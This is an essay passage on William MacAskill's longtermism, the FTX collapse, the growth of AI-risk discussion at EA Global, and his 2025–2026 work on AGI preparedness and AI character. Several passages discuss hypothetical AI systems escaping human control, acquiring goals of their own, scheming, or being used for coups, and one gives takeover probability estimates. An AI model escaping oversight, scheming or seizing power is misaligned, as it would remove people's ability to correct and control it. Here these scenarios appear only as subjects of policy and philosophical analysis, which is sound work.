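This leads to two routes to a better future. One is to ensure that civilisation survives, by preventing extinction, a collapse without recovery, or long stagnation. The other is to improve the values that guide it. MacAskill came to the second route more recently, and his main evidence for it is the abolition of slavery. Drawing on historical research, he argues that abolition depended heavily on particular campaigners and could have failed, even though it can look like an inevitable result of economic progress. *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022), a profile of him in *TIME*, reports that he kept a portrait of one of these campaigners, the Quaker Benjamin Lay, on his desk. He pointed out that abolition had taken almost 300 years, from the first public protest against American slavery in 1688 to the Saudi ban in 1962.

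That history supports contingency better than persistence. If values can change so much in three centuries, they could change back in the next three, and a victory today might matter little in a million years. The argument needs some way for values to stop changing, and AI's main role in the book is to provide one.

The danger is value lock-in, which was discussed in the hinge debate. Past rulers tried to make their beliefs permanent, but they died, their successors disagreed and rivals survived elsewhere. An AI that could do everything a person can would remove some of these limits. People can copy software exactly, so a system's goals could outlast any human being or institution. Whoever first controlled such systems, or the systems themselves if they escaped control, might also have no serious rivals left.

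His remedy is to preserve many moral views and delay irreversible decisions until people have had time to reflect. He admits that this is somewhat paradoxical, since a society may have to entrench some institutions, such as free debate, to stop anyone from entrenching everything else.

AI takes up a modest part of the book. It dominates one of the ten chapters, on lock-in, while the chapter on extinction is mainly about engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Collapse and stagnation have a chapter each. MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed most people, though burning the easily reached coal now would make it harder to industrialise again. Stagnation worries him because a world that stopped advancing could be stuck for centuries with the means to destroy itself and no better defences. Bajekal listed AI last of four risks MacAskill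 had analysed, after climate change, man-made pathogens and nuclear weapons.

AI is more important to the book's argument than the number of pages about it suggests. Without AI, the case for improving values would lose the most plausible way to make those values permanent, while the case for survival would be almost unchanged.

The case for survival depends on the disputed claim that good lives are worth creating. Many people think that improving people's lives is good but that creating happy people is neutral, in which case nobody loses anything if trillions of future people never exist. MacAskill argues that this view is inconsistent. Suppose that adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with an even better life. Then the two additions must be equally good, but the second is plainly better. A defender of neutrality can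 answer that some outcomes can't be ranked precisely, so adding a person can make the world neither better nor worse without leaving it exactly as good. This blocks the inference, so MacAskill's argument is not a proof. He also replies that we are uncertain about population ethics, and that even moderate confidence that good lives are worth creating makes preventing extinction very important. The work on values depends much less on this dispute, because it aims at better lives for whoever does exist.

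Survival is also worth much less if the future will be bad. MacAskill is cautiously optimistic because people often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely do so with bad things. However, much of the worst suffering is a by-product of pursuing other things. According to Bajekal, people kill about 80 billion land animals for food each year, and hardly any of these people want the animals to suffer.

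Other critics looked at where longtermism came from and whom it served. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, described it as an outgrowth of effective altruism, a philanthropic programme inspired by utilitarianism whose groups came to direct over $400 million a year. Longtermism's origins can't settle whether its premises are true, but they matter more to a related objection that MacAskill discussed with Bajekal, that the movement shares the values behind existing power structures and leaves individuals to fix problems too large for them. He accepted that institutions must change and said that many effective altruists worked on policy, but thought that well-off people could use the objection as an excuse to do nothing. That is a fair answer about individual duty, but it doesn't address the influence of large donors, and most of the movement's new wealth came from two technology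 billionaires.

MacAskill didn't want the movement to work only on the far future. He told Bajekal that he felt much better about projects that looked good in both the short and the long term, and one of his donations that year went to a charity that works to end childhood lead exposure.

### The collapse of FTX

By the time of that profile, the fall in cryptocurrency prices had cut Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth to $12.8 billion, about half the figure in the May post. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, the exchange couldn't pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had been using customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

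The collapse removed most of the $30 billion from MacAskill's calculation. His fallback ratio of 10 to 1 would still be a good return, with $2 billion raised for $200 million, but neither ratio included the damage from being associated with a fraud. Longtermist work lost the most. Bajekal reported that the Future Fund had committed more than $130 million in its first four months, mostly to longtermist causes, whereas Open Philanthropy had put 28% of its 2021 grants into them.

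MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the fund, resigned. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), which he first posted on Twitter, he wrote that if FTX's leaders had misused customers' money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He rejected the idea that the ends justify the means, and pointed to passages in his and Ord's books where they had done the same. He also admitted that he was "probably wrong" to have thought it speculative and unlikely that people would misuse the movement's ideas to do harm.

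The collapse also exposed an error in how MacAskill had judged Bankman-Fried. In May he had praised him for being vegan and driving a Corolla, having argued that frugality is good evidence of moral seriousness because it is hard to fake. Frugality shows that someone is willing to give up comfort, but it is weak evidence that they won't misuse other people's money. In *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes* in 2023, MacAskill said that he would be less ready to infer integrity from veganism or plans to give away a fortune, and that he wanted governance that followed the rule "trust but verify". He wrote that he had known nothing of the fraud and, even in hindsight, didn't think he had had reason to suspect it.

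It is harder to settle whether MacAskill missed warnings. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he said that people who left Alameda after a dispute in 2018 had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless and a poor manager. They had also expected Alameda to fail, so its later success seemed to prove them wrong, and some of them later traded on FTX or worked with the Future Fund. A reader replied that *TIME* had also reported complaints about ethics made directly to MacAskill. Another reader said that in November 2021 he himself had put the risk of customers losing their funds at 10% a year, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments rather than fraud. He said he had tried to discuss his concerns, but many people were too busy or uninterested. Some people therefore had relevant information, but the movement had no reliable way of putting it together.

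*How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) draws a similar lesson. It blames the habit of relying on well-meaning individuals when institutions should restrain risk-taking, rather than longtermism or utilitarianism. MacAskill's position in 2022 illustrates the problem. When 80,000 Hours (2022) interviewed him about the book, he was advising the Future Fund while serving as a trustee of all three organisations he had helped found.

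A donor's crime doesn't refute longtermism, which depends on whether future people matter, how many there may be, and whether we can affect their lives. But it is evidence about how safe it is to spread such a view. Somebody who believes enormous value depends on their money has a motive to take enormous risks, and some readers of MacAskill's 2024 post thought this kind of reasoning had contributed to the fraud. The motive comes from trying to do as much good as possible with few limits on the means, though, so a donor who cared only about malaria could reason the same way.

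MacAskill said little in public about FTX for more than a year. He explained in *Personal reflections on FTX* that his lawyers had advised him not to speak publicly about it, and that the law firm investigating for CEA's parent charity had suggested it might resign if he published his draft.

In 2023 MacAskill announced that he would avoid giving opening and closing talks at EA Global for the time being and would leave the parent charity's board, on which he had served for eleven years. He said FTX was only part of the reason. During the book's publicity he had also realized how many people saw him as the movement's spokesperson, and he called having others give the talks "an easy win". He still planned to promote effective altruism in public and to continue his research on priorities, especially in light of the past year's "astonishing (and terrifying)" developments in AI.

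## AI risk's place at EA Global and MacAskill's return in 2025

When MacAskill gave up opening and closing talks in 2023, AI risk had already been prominent at EA Global for eight years. It was the subject of the 2015 conference's main panel, which featured Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended for Vox, called the panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

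Matthews had known the movement mainly for its donations to health charities and its work for farm animals, and the weekend worried him. He opened his article, which NextBillion reprinted, by writing that effective altruism had begun with global poverty and was turning to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes his explanation that, on Bostrom's estimates, the future could hold so many people that even a tiny cut in extinction risk would be worth more than preventing the genocide of a billion.

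People in the movement thought Matthews had given a lopsided picture. *Effective altruism is a big tent* described those who focused on AI as a minority, and pointed out that just before the panel the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argued that the case for safety research didn't depend on minute probabilities, since the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. But a commenter who had also been at the conference confirmed hearing the kind of argument Matthews described.

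Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says it is now "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss the technology. He still recalls that AI dominated the conference and that most of his conversations there were about it. One reporter's conversations aren't a representative sample, and he may have remembered best what surprised him. But his critics mostly disputed how many people worked on AI and whether they were right to, rather than how much they talked about it.

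### Wiblin's talk in 2016

MacAskill and Ord didn't mention AI in the next year's opening keynote, but Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours did in another talk at the same conference, *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (Wiblin, 2016). He spoke about the effects of our actions after everyone now alive is dead. He guessed that if more than ten generations are still to come, our effects on them, though harder to predict, probably matter more than our effects on the living.

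He then asked what would make those generations better off. He thought most effective altruists implicitly assumed that a richer, healthier and better educated humanity would cope better with whatever came. This makes sense if the main threats are natural, such as supervolcanoes, but is much less clear if they come from people, because growth also helps people do harm. Soviet industrialisation moved millions out of unproductive farm work, but it also gave Stalin the means to build nuclear weapons soon after the United States.

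Wiblin therefore favoured speeding up whatever humanity most needs before it acquires more dangerous technology. His list included international peace, better judgement in government, wider moral concern, and AI alignment, which means making machines smarter than us act in human interests. He thought that reducing poverty was probably good for the long run too, but that it received more than half of the movement's effort and donations, perhaps more than the arguments for it justified.

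Wiblin gave this talk three years before MacAskill previewed his book on the long-term future at EA Global London. Wiblin said he was "stealing a lot of ideas from Bostrom", whose paper on the subject dated from 2003, and that people had known about the problem for years. MacAskill may have encouraged such work in private, and he had co-founded the organisation that employed Wiblin, but the longtermist argument reached the conference without his keynotes.

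Wiblin's estimate also helps reconcile Matthews's account with those of his critics. In 2015 and 2016, AI could easily dominate conversation at a conference while most of the movement's money went to fighting poverty.

### From one panel to a whole conference

Evidence about the next few years is mostly attendees' impressions and selected recordings, which can't give a reliable count of sessions by cause. Eldred wrote in *Two different events, two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks* that people who build AI or study its implications were "heavily represented" at EA Global in 2017. The recordings from San Francisco in 2022 include talks on AI governance and alignment, but also farmed animals, and the closing talk was about GiveWell.

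In February 2024, the organisers held the first EA Global devoted to global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, in the Bay Area. They said in their announcement that attendees at their Bay Area events had long focused on such risks, particularly AI safety. Attendees who worked on other causes had found few colleagues there. For London that year, the organisers expected about half of the content to concern AI and other catastrophic risks. They announced London speakers on foreign aid and farmed animals as well as on AI.

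The February conference drew 820 people. EA Global's review reported that, of the 184 people who answered a survey, 37% found it more valuable than a standard EA Global and 9% less valuable. People who disliked the theme had good reason to stay at home, so the survey probably overstates its appeal. About 90% of respondents said they would more likely than not have come without the theme, which suggests that it mostly drew people who were already interested in EA Global. Some attendees complained of too much about AI and too little about the other risks.

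Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether specialisation was wise. One called it "quite corrosive" to the goal of a broad movement. An animal advocate replied that EA Global was already three or four barely related conferences in one building, where conversations between strangers typically ended once one had said "animals" and the other "AI".

### Explanations of AI's rise

AI risk's rise at EA Global mostly didn't follow MacAskill's keynotes, which suggests they weren't what gave it its place there. The 2015 panel came before he is known to have given a talk on AI at the conference. The conference on catastrophic risks took place after he had stepped back, and even for the 2023 Bay Area conference, Bergman's *EAG Talks* lists Ord as the opening speaker. MacAskill may still have helped indirectly by urging audiences in 2017 and 2018 to stay open to strange ideas. But that advice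 applied to insect welfare as much as to AI, and insect welfare never took up half a programme, so the advice alone is unlikely to explain AI's rise.

Local audiences explain more. The same organisation ran the London and San Francisco conferences, and MacAskill spoke at both, yet AI was more prominent in the Bay Area, where many people work in technology. The philosopher Alice Crary has argued that the movement's roots lay partly in AI circles from the start. Her argument fits the 2015 conference well. It is also compatible with Matthews's impression that the movement began with poverty, since the people who talked about AI could be quite separate from the charities that received most of the donations.

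Funding partly explains what happened later. EA Global's organisers said that most of their money came from donors who wanted to build up work on catastrophic risks, notably a team at Open Philanthropy. Donors who cared most about animals or global health had given them little. Open Philanthropy's interest was partly due to Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012 and later changed his mind about AI. His change of mind can't explain the 2015 panel, but it later made much more money available for the field.

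Still, funding doesn't fully explain the focus on AI. The funders' grants also paid for general conferences, and most of the events team leaned towards catastrophic risks themselves. When a reader asked an organiser what they would do with two or three times the budget, the organiser said they would push harder for a general event in the Bay Area but would probably spend the money on travel grants first. The organiser wasn't sure more money would much change the balance between specialised and general events.

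Progress in AI then drew people into AI safety who had not been persuaded by conference speakers. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarised more than 25 conversations held around the February conference, mostly with senior people in the field, and reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, partly because existing organisations had moved staff into it. By 2025 AI safety was influencing effective altruism rather than the other way round, and MacAskill worried that it was taking over the movement.

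### The conversation with Tom Davidson

MacAskill spoke at EA Global again in February 2025, at the Bay Area conference. EA Global had announced the conference in general terms, without the catastrophic-risk label. He spoke with Tom Davidson, his colleague at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. The conversation has no transcript, but they mainly discussed how AI could help people seize power and what the best achievable future would be.

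Both subjects go beyond AI safety's usual concern that AI systems will escape human control. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Perfectly obedient AI could replace them, making a coup easier. A society could also avoid every catastrophe and still waste most of its potential, for example by mistreating vast numbers of conscious machines.

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill called his new field "AGI preparedness". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a human expert. People in the field look for neglected problems that such AI might bring, and that might be about as important as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic.

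### Effective altruism in the age of AGI

That October, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) asked what the whole movement should do about these problems. He rejected two answers he had been hearing. Some people working on AI regarded effective altruism as a legacy movement that had helped them notice AI early and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

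His "third way" was for the movement to make the transition to a world with AGI one of its main missions, while continuing its older work. He described its current menu as global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and "meta" work on the movement itself. To these he added eleven more, most of them directly about AI:

- the character that companies give their AI systems, the welfare of those systems, and their economic and political rights
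- AI-driven persuasion, and the use of AI to improve reasoning and coordination
- coups by people using AI, the preservation of democracy, and "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence little by little
- the governance of space, risks of suffering on a vast scale, and research into overall strategy

He suggested that these areas might make up 30% or more of the movement's teaching material, and that about half of its online debate might be about the transition to AGI. The share of members working mainly outside the classic causes might start at perhaps 15% and rise to 30% or more.

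His main reason was that the other areas were neglected. Some companies offered new AI safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, and several fellowships trained people for such jobs. Almost nothing similar existed for the other areas. Their neglect is also a practical difficulty, because an area with few organisations can't employ many people. MacAskill accepted that most people should wait until the areas had matured, and compared their state to that of AI takeover risk in about 2014.

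He also argued that a typical university group member is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would begin around 2028. If AGI came soon, that would be too late for much of the technical work, but questions about rights or political power would remain open for longer.

MacAskill also thought that the movement had become intellectually adrift. Since the collapse of FTX, he wrote, it had worried too much about its public image and too little about which ideas were true. He supported the idea of a movement based on principles, but feared that people were using that idea as cover for the "same old cause-areas we always had". He had made a similar point in 2016 when he called for a search for Cause X, but he now had a long list of candidates.

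MacAskill denied that he had left effective altruism for AI. He presented his change of focus as an application of effective altruism's principles, and said he would reassess it in about five years. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that AI wouldn't surpass humans within ten years.

### Objections to the essay

Ord argued in the comments that even someone who thinks AI will probably take over has reason to plan for a world where it doesn't. In his example, there is a 90% chance of takeover and, if we avoid it, a 90% chance of wasting most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a nearly ideal future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Solving either problem completely would raise it to 10%. Halving both risks would raise it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and would probably be easier.

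MacAskill thought a typical pessimist would give different numbers, such as a 90% risk of takeover and a 50% loss of value from other causes. The expected value of the future would then be 5% of the ideal. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise it to 50%, and halving both problems would raise it to about 41%. He still favoured some work on both, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

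But his numbers support the pessimist more than he suggested. By his estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds five times as much expected value as cutting the other loss by one point. Someone who accepts them should spend their next hour on preventing takeover unless the neglected problems are at least five times easier to reduce. They might be, since so few people have tried, but this is the claim in the essay that most needs support.

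RobertM, another commenter, didn't think the risk of takeover was the real point of disagreement. He expected a superintelligence to take control of events whether it was friendly or not, so preserving democracy would hardly matter afterwards unless it affected which kind we got. MacAskill's list makes more sense if human institutions still shape events for some time after AGI arrives.

Wei Dai feared that the new causes could do harm. Some of the problems, such as working out which machines are conscious, might take decades to solve. People who built careers on solving them quickly would become overconfident in their solutions and less willing to support a long pause in AI development.

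MacAskill answered that he favoured slowing down, and even pausing once AI reached human level, but thought that short pauses would bring most of the benefit. In his view, extending a pause from six months to a year is worth at least as much as extending one from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve.

Wei Dai replied that this may fail if humanity has to solve several problems at once, and gave a formula to illustrate it. Suppose the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. The second decade adds half as much as the first. But with four such independent problems, the chance of solving them all goes from about 6% to 32% to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. This is a good reason to want a long pause, but short ones can still be useful, since even in this example the first year adds nearly two percentage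 points.

In April 2026 Michael Dickens asked a related question. If MacAskill wanted a pause at human level, shouldn't groundwork for one, such as international agreements and tracking AI chips, rank at least as high as anything on his list? The question is a hard one for the essay because a pause would give people more time for every other item, and the essay doesn't compare the two kinds of work.

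Other objections concerned the movement more than AI. Nick Laing thought MacAskill had judged the movement too much by its ideas and too little by its results, and noted that GiveWell had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill answered that a movement can do a lot of good without doing the most good, and that social movements often get stuck on old priorities. The commenter cb warned that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it, and that early mistakes could send a young field in the wrong direction. Another commenter, zdgroff, agreed that AI raised issues besides takeover but didn't want AI to take up more than 50% to 60% of the discussion.

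### MacAskill in 2026

It isn't clear whether MacAskill has spoken at EA Global since February 2025. In the October essay he described that year's London conference as "vibrant and exciting", which suggests that he attended. Two Effective Altruism listings give dates for the 2026 conferences in the Bay Area, London and, in October, New York, but neither includes speakers. *Fireside chat with Will MacAskill* advertised a talk after the London conference in May 2026, but this was a separate event run by LISA, an AI safety organisation.

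His public work that year mostly followed the programme he had set out in the essay. Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists articles from March on concrete projects in AGI preparedness and on AI character. His public case still included the older causes, however. In Sam Harris's podcast *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), he discussed global health and pandemics as well as the concentration of power through AI.

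MacAskill explained his interest in AI character in an interview with 80,000 Hours published in April, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026). He said that millions of people already ask AI systems for advice, and that he expects these systems eventually to do nearly all of the economy's work. Deciding their character is therefore like choosing the dispositions of the world's entire workforce, and for now a few people at a few companies make that choice.

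MacAskill wants AI to be somewhere between a tool that does whatever its user says and an agent whose aims are entirely its own. For example, it might encourage someone with an ethical dilemma to reflect, but it shouldn't try to convert them to a particular moral theory. He took seriously the argument that complete obedience would be safer, because an AI with no goals of its own has no reason to seize power, and any sign of scheming would be an obvious warning.

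But he wasn't sure such an AI would stay that way. It learns from text written by people who have goals, so it might pick up an arbitrary goal unless its makers gave it a good one. It might also come to resemble the sort of person who obeys any order, whom he compared to a psychopath. He thought only experiments could settle which design is less likely to lead to a takeover. Even if the obedient design proved less likely to do so, the danger he had discussed with Davidson would remain, because someone planning a coup would want an AI that never refuses.
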